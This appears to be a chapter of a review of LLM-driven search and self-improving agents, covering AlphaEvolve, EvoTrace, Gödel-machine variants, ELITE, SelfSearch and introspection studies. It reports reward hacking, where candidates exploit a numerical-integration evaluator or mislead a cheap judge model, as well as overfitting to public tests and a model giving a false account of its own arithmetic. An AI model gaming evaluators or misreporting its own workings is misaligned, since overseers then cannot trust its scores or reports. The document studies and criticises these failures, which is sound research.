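In mathematics, AlphaEvolve searches for specific objects, called constructions, that beat the best known example by some measure. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The method taught in school uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen published one that needs 49 and can be applied recursively to speed up the multiplication of much larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found the first such method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

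AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly. Starting from a standard program, it evolved one that searches for such methods by numerical optimization. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The winning program came from 15 successive edits. Among other things, these added random noise to help the program explore and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half numbers. The researchers had asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, so at least one of the useful ideas came from them.

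*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this indirect approach as its standard method and calls it search mode. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, while a computer can often score a mathematical object almost instantly. If each call produced only one object, an ordinary search without a language model could try vastly more. In search mode, each call instead produces a search program, which gets a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call can lead to millions of attempts. The best programs tend to explore widely early in a run and make small refinements later.

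These programs resemble the Self-Taught Optimizer's improver, except that they are not used to improve themselves. They can be hard to interpret, but this matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because the final object can be checked without knowing how the program found it.

A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Some of the improvements were tiny. AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound for a problem that Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Other gains were larger. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound for a constant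 that describes how flat a certain kind of curve can be from 0.889 to 0.961, where the maximum possible value is 1.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where they were not experts. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find.

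A few results led to more general knowledge. In what the team calls generalizer mode, a candidate has to solve a problem for every size, and the evaluator scores it on many sizes at once. AlphaEvolve was used this way on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. For the three-dimensional version over finite number systems, it found a construction that seemed to work for a whole family of prime numbers. Other AI systems later explained why the construction works. Deep Think derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify completely.

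### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

These results depend on evaluators that rarely or never score a candidate wrongly. If an evaluator has an error that candidates can exploit, a long search is likely to find it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points and so can miss what happens between them. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and every time it eventually arrived at a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method. These functions received impossibly high scores, above the limit of 0.411 that mathematicians had already proved for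 the true value.

Similar loopholes appeared elsewhere in the project. Some evaluators were supposed to check that a condition held everywhere, for instance that a function was never negative, but checked it only at selected points. Others relied partly on a cheap language model, which candidates could mislead. The remedy was to leave less room for approximation. For the overlap problem, the team said they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, because this had worked on related problems. A program can calculate the overlap of such functions exactly.

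The strongest results already had this protection. In the matrix multiplication search, the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method, so small numerical errors could not make a false method look correct. For the spheres in 11 dimensions, the search only had to bring the total overlap below a tiny threshold, because a mathematical argument guarantees that an exact arrangement then exists.

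Google's engineering projects restricted the search in a comparable way. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running a job. The tiling rule changes how a multiplication is divided up but not the mathematics. A bad candidate could therefore waste computing power but not give wrong answers. Where the search could not be restricted this way, as with the attention code, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

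An evaluator can also be accurate but useless for a search. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. If an arrangement's score were the number of cylinders that touch, nearly all small changes would leave it the same. A score based on the distances between cylinders improves with each small step in the right direction, and it worked better and faster.

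Designing such scores takes expertise, but estimates of the effort differ. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover hidden constraints and find scores that led to valid solutions. Some of the gap may exist because setting up one experiment takes less time than learning, over many experiments, what to ask for.

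By 2026, people were applying this kind of search well beyond pure mathematics. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Other projects have applied AlphaEvolve or similar systems to compilers, chip architecture, cosmology and recommendation systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of the open-source versions, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that the method does not depend on anything only Google has.

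### What 121 runs actually changed

A search's final score gives little information about whether the search invented a new algorithm or adjusted a few numbers in an old one. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026) built EvoTrace, a collection of complete records from 121 runs. The runs used four AlphaEvolve-style systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical constructions in Python. The other ten came from AtCoder programming contests, where C++ programs compete for the best score on a problem that has no perfect solution. Each run had 100 iterations, and together they produced over 10,000 programs.

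A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size or the number of attempts without changing the algorithm. A typical example changed a search procedure's cooling rate, a number just below 1 that controls how quickly the procedure stops accepting worse solutions.

Other kinds of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation faster. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and this was the only type on which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's. Pelleriti and colleagues are right that the searches spent most of their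 effort on edits with a lower success rate. But tuning was also more common among the edits that set a new best score than among edits in general, so many tuning edits contributed to the final result.

The searches also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were ones that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had removed. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, another restored the old value a few iterations later, and the cycle began again. The share of such lines grew over the course of the run in 118 of 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but their appendix explains that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Undoing a bad edit can be sensible, but the steady growth is harder to justify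 because it suggests that the model often proposes changes without taking into account that the search has already tried and dropped them.

To measure how much of the progress was tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues separated each program into a structure $s$ and the numbers $\theta$ that it contains. If $f$ is the evaluator's score, the best that tuning alone can achieve with a given structure $s_0$ is

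$$f^{\star}_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f\big(s_0(\theta)\big)$$

Researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical evolutionary runs and had a language model pick out the numbers worth tuning, typically six per program. They then tuned those numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the scores so far to predict which values to try next. Each program got only 24 trials, and the first eight were random. The difference between the evolutionary run's best score and the tuned program's score estimates how much the run gained from further changes to the program's structure.

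This brief tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared 15 tuned programs with the best program of the entire run, and 13 were at least as good. The most extreme case was a problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle. The evolutionary run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886.

So in most of these 15 cases, tuning the numbers with an ordinary optimizer, a much cheaper method, could have achieved as much as the language model's later work. But tuning started from structures that the evolutionary search had already found, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have done as well starting from the first program. These results suggest using the language model to look for new structures and an ordinary optimizer to tune the numbers.

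Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much a breakthrough depends on luck. They took 36 moments at which a run had set a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, which seems too generous because the 76% compares total scores, not gains. If a breakthrough raised a score from 90 to 100, a new program that scores 76 has reproduced none of the gain.

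To test whether higher scores on the contest problems carried over to new tests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the contests' private test cases. During a contest, programs are scored on public cases, and the organizers use the private ones to decide the final result. In the table, "worse" means the public score rose while the private result fell.

| System | Runs | Better on private tests | No change | Worse on private tests |
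|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, though by these counts three did. Most of the losses were small, some only a few rating points, but three were severe. In one of these, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. It may be more striking that only nine of the 30 runs improved on the private tests.

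### How much does the evolution contribute?

If late progress often comes from tuning and much of the search is repetition, a simpler procedure might work as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, which Pelleriti and colleagues cite, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal (2026) found that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary pipelines. A typical baseline in this field samples many independent solutions from the model and keeps the best one, with no archive or lineage of earlier solutions.

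This seems to conflict with AlphaEvolve's own test, in which the version without evolution did clearly worse. Both findings can be true if they come from different kinds of problem. The matrix multiplication program needed 15 successive edits, and a model that starts over each time is unlikely to make them all at once. But if a good solution is only one or two ideas away from the first program, independent attempts will find it about as easily as a search that builds on earlier ones.

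Both findings cast doubt on the value of the more complicated outer loops, but not on black-box search itself, since the simple baselines are black-box searches too. Evidence for a more complicated loop should include, at minimum, a comparison with a simple baseline on the same budget.

The mathematical results still stand, whether they came from new ideas or lucky tuning. The method with 48 multiplications is correct, and an arrangement of 593 spheres improves on one of 592. EvoTrace did show that by the second half of its mathematical runs, a rising score often did not mean the search was inventing better algorithms. It did not include AlphaEvolve itself, though, whose runs can use thousands of samples, while EvoTrace's had 100 iterations.

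### Why a search stalls

A search that keeps only high-scoring candidates makes progress most easily when a large improvement can be divided into small ones that each raise the score. Suppose a better algorithm needs 15 changes and each candidate has a one in ten chance of containing the next one. If every change raises the score, the loop can keep each one as it appears and needs about 150 candidates on average. If the changes help only when all 15 are present, a single candidate has a one in a million billion chance of containing them all.

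Yudkowsky criticized evolution for this lack of foresight. A language model weakens the objection because it can write a whole new component in one edit, although it still has to generate the idea for the component. In the EvoTrace runs, replacing a core part of the algorithm was less common than adjusting numbers, and the final program was typically only four to six edits from the first one. Most of the 100 iterations in a run went into branches that contributed nothing to the result.

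Telling AlphaEvolve how good a solution can be, without telling it how to find one, can restart a stalled search. One problem in the mathematics project was to make Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, as small as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets clearly larger than the best known ones. After Georgiev and colleagues told it only what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the leading terms of the known result. The model apparently already had the mathematics it needed, but the search was stuck on a weaker approach and nothing in the scores indicated that a better one existed.

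In another case, AlphaEvolve needed mathematical knowledge from the team. The task was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the team gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets, which helped it reach 2.6390. Across the project, experts in a subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. Georgiev and colleagues doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

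Human insight also improved a result after the search had finished. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction that Deep Think struggled to analyse. Mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and obtained a better result than AlphaEvolve's.

Some of the waste can be reduced without any insight. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model which lines earlier edits deleted, or filtering out candidates that bring them back. A conventional optimizer could take over the tuning. These changes would leave more of the search budget for new ideas, but the ideas would still have to come from the language model or the people who instruct it. A stronger model may supply more of them. On the Nikodym problem, a cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions, and in AlphaEvolve's own tests, better language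 models produced better results.

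## How much self-knowledge do these searches already use?

Black-box search and self-understanding differ by degree, because the search puts no limit on what the proposer may know. The outer loop keeps a candidate because it scored well, but the candidate can come from a random change or from a careful study of the agent's failures. Researchers have given the proposer more and more information, and in late 2026 two groups removed task scores from the search.

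### What the proposer gets to see

Random mutation uses the least information. The genetic programming of the 1980s altered and recombined programs at random and kept those that did well, without using any information about how they worked.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from standard evolutionary search, in which the language model can read the parent's code but gets a score that measures only how good the parent was, without identifying what is wrong with it. Organon also lets its agent study the history of the search and rewrite the search procedure. For example, if most attempts have gone into one family of programs with shrinking gains, the agent can build a tool that measures this and then change how it picks parents. The evaluator and the number of attempts stay fixed. On ten optimization problems, Organon's average score on held-out tests was 20.5% higher than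 EvoX's, one of the systems in the EvoTrace records.

A search for better algorithms needs no knowledge of the agent that runs it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates changes to an agent from changes to the program it is writing, and puts AlphaEvolve's search in the second group. By the paper's definition, an agent has evolved only if it keeps a change, uses it in later work and does better as a result.

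Changes to the agent itself are usually based on a record of its behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the log of one failed task and suggests an improvement. But a single failure may come from a flaw in the agent or from an oddity of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. In the first, the model reads one agent's attempts at two tasks and looks for a weakness that appears in both. In the second, it compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the archive. If one agent succeeded, the model works out what it did differently and adapts that behaviour to the other agent's code. Neither comparison needs extra task runs, because the logs already exist from ordinary testing.

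Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simplified model. An agent is a list of features, each either right or faulty, and it solves a task only if every feature the task needs is right. An editor looking at a failure has a set of suspects $C$. If $M$ is the set of features that are really faulty, and the editor repairs a faulty feature with probability $s$ once it has picked one, the chance that an edit fixes something is

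$$p = s \cdot \Pr_{\ell \sim C}\left[\ell \in M\right]$$

Suppose a task needs five features and one of them is faulty. The editor picks the faulty one a fifth of the time. If a second failed task shares only two of those features, and both failures have the same cause, the editor picks the faulty one half the time. The proof that comparisons help depends on the failures having the same cause. If the causes differ, the two tasks may share no faulty feature, and the comparison then leads the editor to the wrong part of the code.

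In the experiments, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine had the same starting agent, the same model and 200 task runs each. On about 60 Polyglot exercises, the starting agent solved 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine led by only three tasks, 78.3% to 73.3%.

The ablations fit the theory less well. Without the comparison across tasks, the Polyglot result fell to 79.7%, and without the comparison across branches, it fell to 74.6%. Both scores are within about two tasks of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither comparison. If each comparison makes edits more accurate, each should have helped on its own. Liu and colleagues did few independent runs, so luck may explain some of the gap. The final Polyglot agent does seem better in general, since it also solved 55.0% of a set of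 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, compared with 41.7% for the starting agent. That doesn't show how often the method would produce such an agent.

### Judging an agent by reading its code

A model can also assess an agent before anyone runs it. In SIFT, the system that Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, describe, a judge model receives the complete source files of two agents and picks the one it expects to be better. It never sees the benchmark tasks or their results. SIFT turns these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

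$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

The ranking and the benchmark scores together determine which agents become parents and which get tested first. A new agent needs at most ten comparisons, which cost about 4 cents each, while running the same agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the benchmark. On Polyglot, the rank correlation was 0.68 (1 means identical order) when the judge was given whole files, and 0.40 when it was given only the sequence of edits. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 0.72 across 20 agents.

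In one Terminal-Bench search, reading helped a judge pick a better agent than the search score did. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the top scorer solved 19 and the judge's favourite 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The judge's favourite solved 32.7 on average, while the top scorer solved 25.0, slightly fewer than the starting agent's 26.0. The judge had noticed that the top scorer's main addition, a step for checking its work, was switched off by default, and that its new shell tool started afresh with every call although it was presented as remembering earlier ones. The smaller test inside the search missed the problem, but the repeated full runs did show that the agent was no better than the original, so Fu and colleagues go too far when they write that no benchmark score could have revealed this.

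This is closer to code review by a senior colleague than to self-knowledge. In the strongest runs, the judge was more capable than the model doing the coding tasks, and it didn't need to come from the same model family. With a small Qwen model as the coder, a larger Qwen judge led to an agent that solved 31.1% of Polyglot, and a GPT-5.4 judge led to one that solved 32.0%. Fu and colleagues leave to future work whether the coding model could judge its own agents, and they still rely on benchmark runs to confirm an improvement.

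### Searching without task scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark tasks from the search. Its agent edits a copy of itself after reading records of earlier self-edits, which contain the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the code changes. The idea is that editing an agent is a programming job, so whatever hinders it will probably hinder other programming too. In one case, a search tool shortened long lines by cutting out the middle, which could hide the text the agent was looking for. A later agent saw this in the records and changed the tool to centre each excerpt on the match.

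SelfSearch runs two lineages of agents side by side. The instructions for one are to add missing abilities, and for the other to get better at changing course when a plan fails. Each can read the other's latest record. Every new agent becomes the next editor in its lineage, whether or not it is an improvement. The search stops after ten generations, and Yang and colleagues then test the last agent of each lineage.

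They report one search for each of two model pairs. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the agent and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna ran it on the benchmarks. In the second, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the agent and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran it. The table lists the two final agents from each search.

| Benchmark | GPT, start | GPT, final agents | DeepSeek, start | DeepSeek, final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
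| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

The two agents' average score beat the starting agent's in all six comparisons, by one to seven points. One agent did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, and another solved one fewer task on SWE-bench Multilingual. With more reasoning time and looser limits, one of the DeepSeek agents solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, as many as OpenAI's Codex solved with the same model in a public comparison.

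Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that used scores, each making ten edits and testing them on ten SWE-bench tasks. Results on the other 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks were close. With DeepSeek, both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%, and the better of the two scored searches reached 86.4%. With GPT, the SelfSearch agents solved 78.2% and 75.5%, and the better scored search reached 77.3%. SelfSearch cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek, while the scored searches cost between $7.53 and $12.35. However, the scored searches are weak baselines, because results on ten tasks barely distinguish skill from luck, and the budgets were not equal.

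The evidence that the records themselves matter is thin. Without them, the average on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. When the original agent made every edit, the average fell by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. Each drop amounts to two to four tasks per agent and comes from a single search.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, present a stronger test of whether a search can do without scores. Their system, ELITE, works in rounds:

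1. A language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. It builds each improvement on its own copy of the same parent agent.
3. It reads the seven results and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ideas.

In one round, for example, one copy had a shell tool that reported whether a command had failed, another had a tool that could read very long output without getting stuck, and the combined agent could do both.

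ELITE still runs code before accepting it. Scripts check that each copy compiles and loads its tools, and short trials check that the combined agent handles tool calls correctly and stops when it should. If the combined agent fails, ELITE keeps the parent for the next round. These checks test whether an agent works at all but don't measure how well it does its job.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three began with the same agent and used DeepSeek V4 Flash for both editing and task work. The two older systems tested their candidates on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and used about 800 task runs per search. The table averages each system's success rates over three independent searches, but the cost and time figures for the two older systems come from one search each.

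| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) | Cost of search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 | 43.2 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 | 15.7 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 | 4.9 hours |

ELITE came within three points of the scored searches on the tasks those searches had trained on, and did better on the two benchmarks that no system had used. Its eight-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only four tasks, but the standard deviation between runs was at most about three points. The time saving depends partly on how many jobs each system ran in parallel. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again trailed slightly on SWE-bench Pro and led on the other two benchmarks, although each older system was run only once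 with that model.

One of ELITE's own ablations suggests that the scored searches did not overfit to SWE-bench Pro. Ren and colleagues ran a version that made a single improvement per round, with no combining and no task scores. It rose from 60.0% to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro and stayed at exactly 64.0% on both other benchmarks. This is almost the same pattern as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though the search used no SWE-bench Pro tasks. It was only one run, but it suggests that almost any sensible repair to this particular starting agent raises its SWE-bench Pro score.

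### Self-knowledge or engineering knowledge?

These results seem to support Yudkowsky's argument that a mind which understands its own design can improve without blind trial and error. ELITE's model reads the agent's design, predicts which changes will help, and plans several together. ELITE nearly matches systems that tested their candidates hundreds of times. Understanding a scaffold can evidently replace much of the scoring, at least early on.

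It is less clear that the understanding has to be *self*-understanding. A good programmer who had never seen the agent before could also notice from its code that the shell tool doesn't report failures. The model may be reading the code as that programmer would, even though the code is its own.

The early gains fit this explanation. After one ELITE run, Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies from the first successful round. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.0%. The combined agent scored 81.7%, and the later rounds added only five more points. The starting agent, like the original Darwin Gödel Machine, could edit a file only by replacing the whole file, so there was plenty for a competent engineer to fix.

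The changes were also familiar. The first tools that SelfSearch's GPT agents built included one for replacing an exact piece of text and one for viewing a range of lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine had arrived at the same two tools by testing. Yang and colleagues point out that they resemble interfaces people had already designed for coding agents, and the model may well have learned about those in training. SelfSearch also had one tool for studying its own records, but never used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks.

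Some of the knowledge came from the researchers. Yang and colleagues refined SelfSearch's instructions after watching pilot searches, and ELITE's prompt includes a warning against accumulating repeated passes over the same task.

If the edits drew on a model's private knowledge of itself, they should suit that model best. Yang and colleagues ran agents edited by one model family with a model from the other, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the agents that DeepSeek had edited (79.2% and 76.7%) than with those its own family had edited (77.5% and 75.0%), while DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better with the agents its own family had edited. ELITE's designs also transferred from DeepSeek to Qwen, where they beat those of both scored systems on all three benchmarks.

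In several of these systems, the model that makes or guides the edits isn't even the one that does the tasks.

| System | What informs an edit | Do task scores guide the search? | Does one model both edit and do the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The log of one failed task | Yes | A separate model makes the diagnosis |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Logs compared across tasks or branches | Yes | Yes |
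| SIFT | Failure logs, with a judge comparing source code | Partly | No |
| SelfSearch | Records of earlier self-edits | No | No |
| ELITE | Source code and trial versions | No | Yes |

None of these systems gives the editor access to the language model's internal computation. The editor reads only code, logs or scores, which an outside engineer could read too. SelfSearch's records come closest to introspection because they include the model's reasoning, but that reasoning is written text that another model can read just as well.

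ELITE leaves a little more room for doubt, because the same model edits the agent and does its tasks. The model might suggest reporting failed commands because it has some sense that it tends to overlook them, and that edit would look the same as one drawn from textbooks. A fairly direct test would be to give the same source code to a different model of equal programming skill and see whether its edits help less. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Ren and colleagues attribute the edits to the model's programming knowledge and its access to the source code, which is the simpler explanation on present evidence.

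Reading code may also become less useful as the obvious faults disappear. Ren and colleagues expect the remaining problems to depend more on how the agent behaves during tasks, which is easier to see in logs than in source code. They don't yet know when this happens. ELITE still raised the SWE-bench Pro score of mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, from 71.7% to 83.3% in one run with Claude Opus 5.5.

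### The check that remains

A search that never scores its candidates can make a system worse without any sign of it. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the SWE-bench Pro score. One of the seven copies in the first successful round solved only 3.3% of the tasks. ELITE had no task results that could have revealed either problem.

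The basic checks also matter a great deal. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%, so the model's judgement alone was not enough to keep the agent working. Scores can help too. A version of ELITE that tested its seven copies on 30 tasks and kept the best one reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 85.6% for the standard version. However, those 30 tasks were among the 60 in the final test, and the scored version did worse on the other benchmarks.

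Both groups had to go back to benchmarks to find out whether their agents had improved. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the changed agent with a frozen copy of the old one, under the same conditions and on tasks not used in the search. SelfSearch and ELITE make this comparison easy because their searches used no tasks. Their final scores are also free of the usual bias towards candidates that scored well by luck.

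But a test at the end comes too late to steer the search. If the final agent is worse than the original, its score won't show which accepted edits made it worse, and someone would have to test the earlier versions to find out. The $8 for an ELITE search doesn't include any of that testing.

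## Is introspection a better guide to self-change than testing?

None of the systems described so far examines the internal states of its language model. A model that could observe its own states might get information about itself that test scores don't provide, and could use it to decide which changes to accept. But to redesign itself, a system has to both identify its current state and predict what a particular change would do. A driver can notice that a car pulls to the left without knowing which repair would fix it. Most research on introspection in language models concerns identifying current states.

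### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model's description of its own thoughts is weak evidence of introspection, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and may just be imitating it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by altering a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed to match.

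He calls the method concept injection. To get a pattern for "dust", he asked the model to talk about dust, recorded its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it computes), and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the dust pattern to its activations while it replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said that it noticed something, and named the right concept. It also had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from seeing "dust" in its own output.

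Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often, so the injections don't simply make it agreeable. The 20% success rate is low, but hard to explain without some causal link between the model's state and its report.

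The model often fails to notice weak injections, and strong ones can take over its reply. In one case, it added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected an injection of "ocean".

The prompt also helps a great deal. In the version that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduces, the researcher tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injection. An agent reviewing its own redesign would be between these two cases, because it would know that something had changed, but nobody could tell it what kind of side effect to look for.

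Other researchers have found similar but fragile signs of introspection in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports them in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Giving Llama a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document raised the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found the results highly sensitive to the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

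That paper separates noticing an injection from knowing what it is about. Lindsey saw hints of the same split. When random patterns with no known meaning were injected more strongly than usual, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in nine of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no visible pattern. A system that redesigns itself could use this kind of detection to notice that something is wrong, but not to identify the problem.

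### What a model cannot report

Even a model that reported on itself with perfect reliability could describe only what it has access to. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried to map the part of a model's processing that it can put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much each internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that these concepts occupy a band of layers in the middle of the network.

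The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small share of what the human brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the circuits that adjust a reader's posture, which the reader cannot observe. If a fault lies in the automatic part of a self-improving model's processing, introspection will not find it, however honest and careful the model's report.

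A model can add correctly and still give a wrong account of how it did so. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. A redesign based on that explanation would therefore improve a procedure the model does not use.

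People make the same mistake. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but when asked, nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read or heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part in it. Both groups seemed to be applying common beliefs about why people do things. An account of one's own behavior therefore has to be compared with an outsider's guess.

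### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An early comparison favoured introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses. A model did this better than a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour, and the researchers took this as evidence of privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models about grammar and word prediction, compared each with other models that had nearly the same knowledge, and found no such advantage.

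Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of behaviour that included bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. One measure was how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, recorded separately for each academic subject. They then asked the models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

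| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| An outside model, about this model | The same past behaviour | 0.28 |
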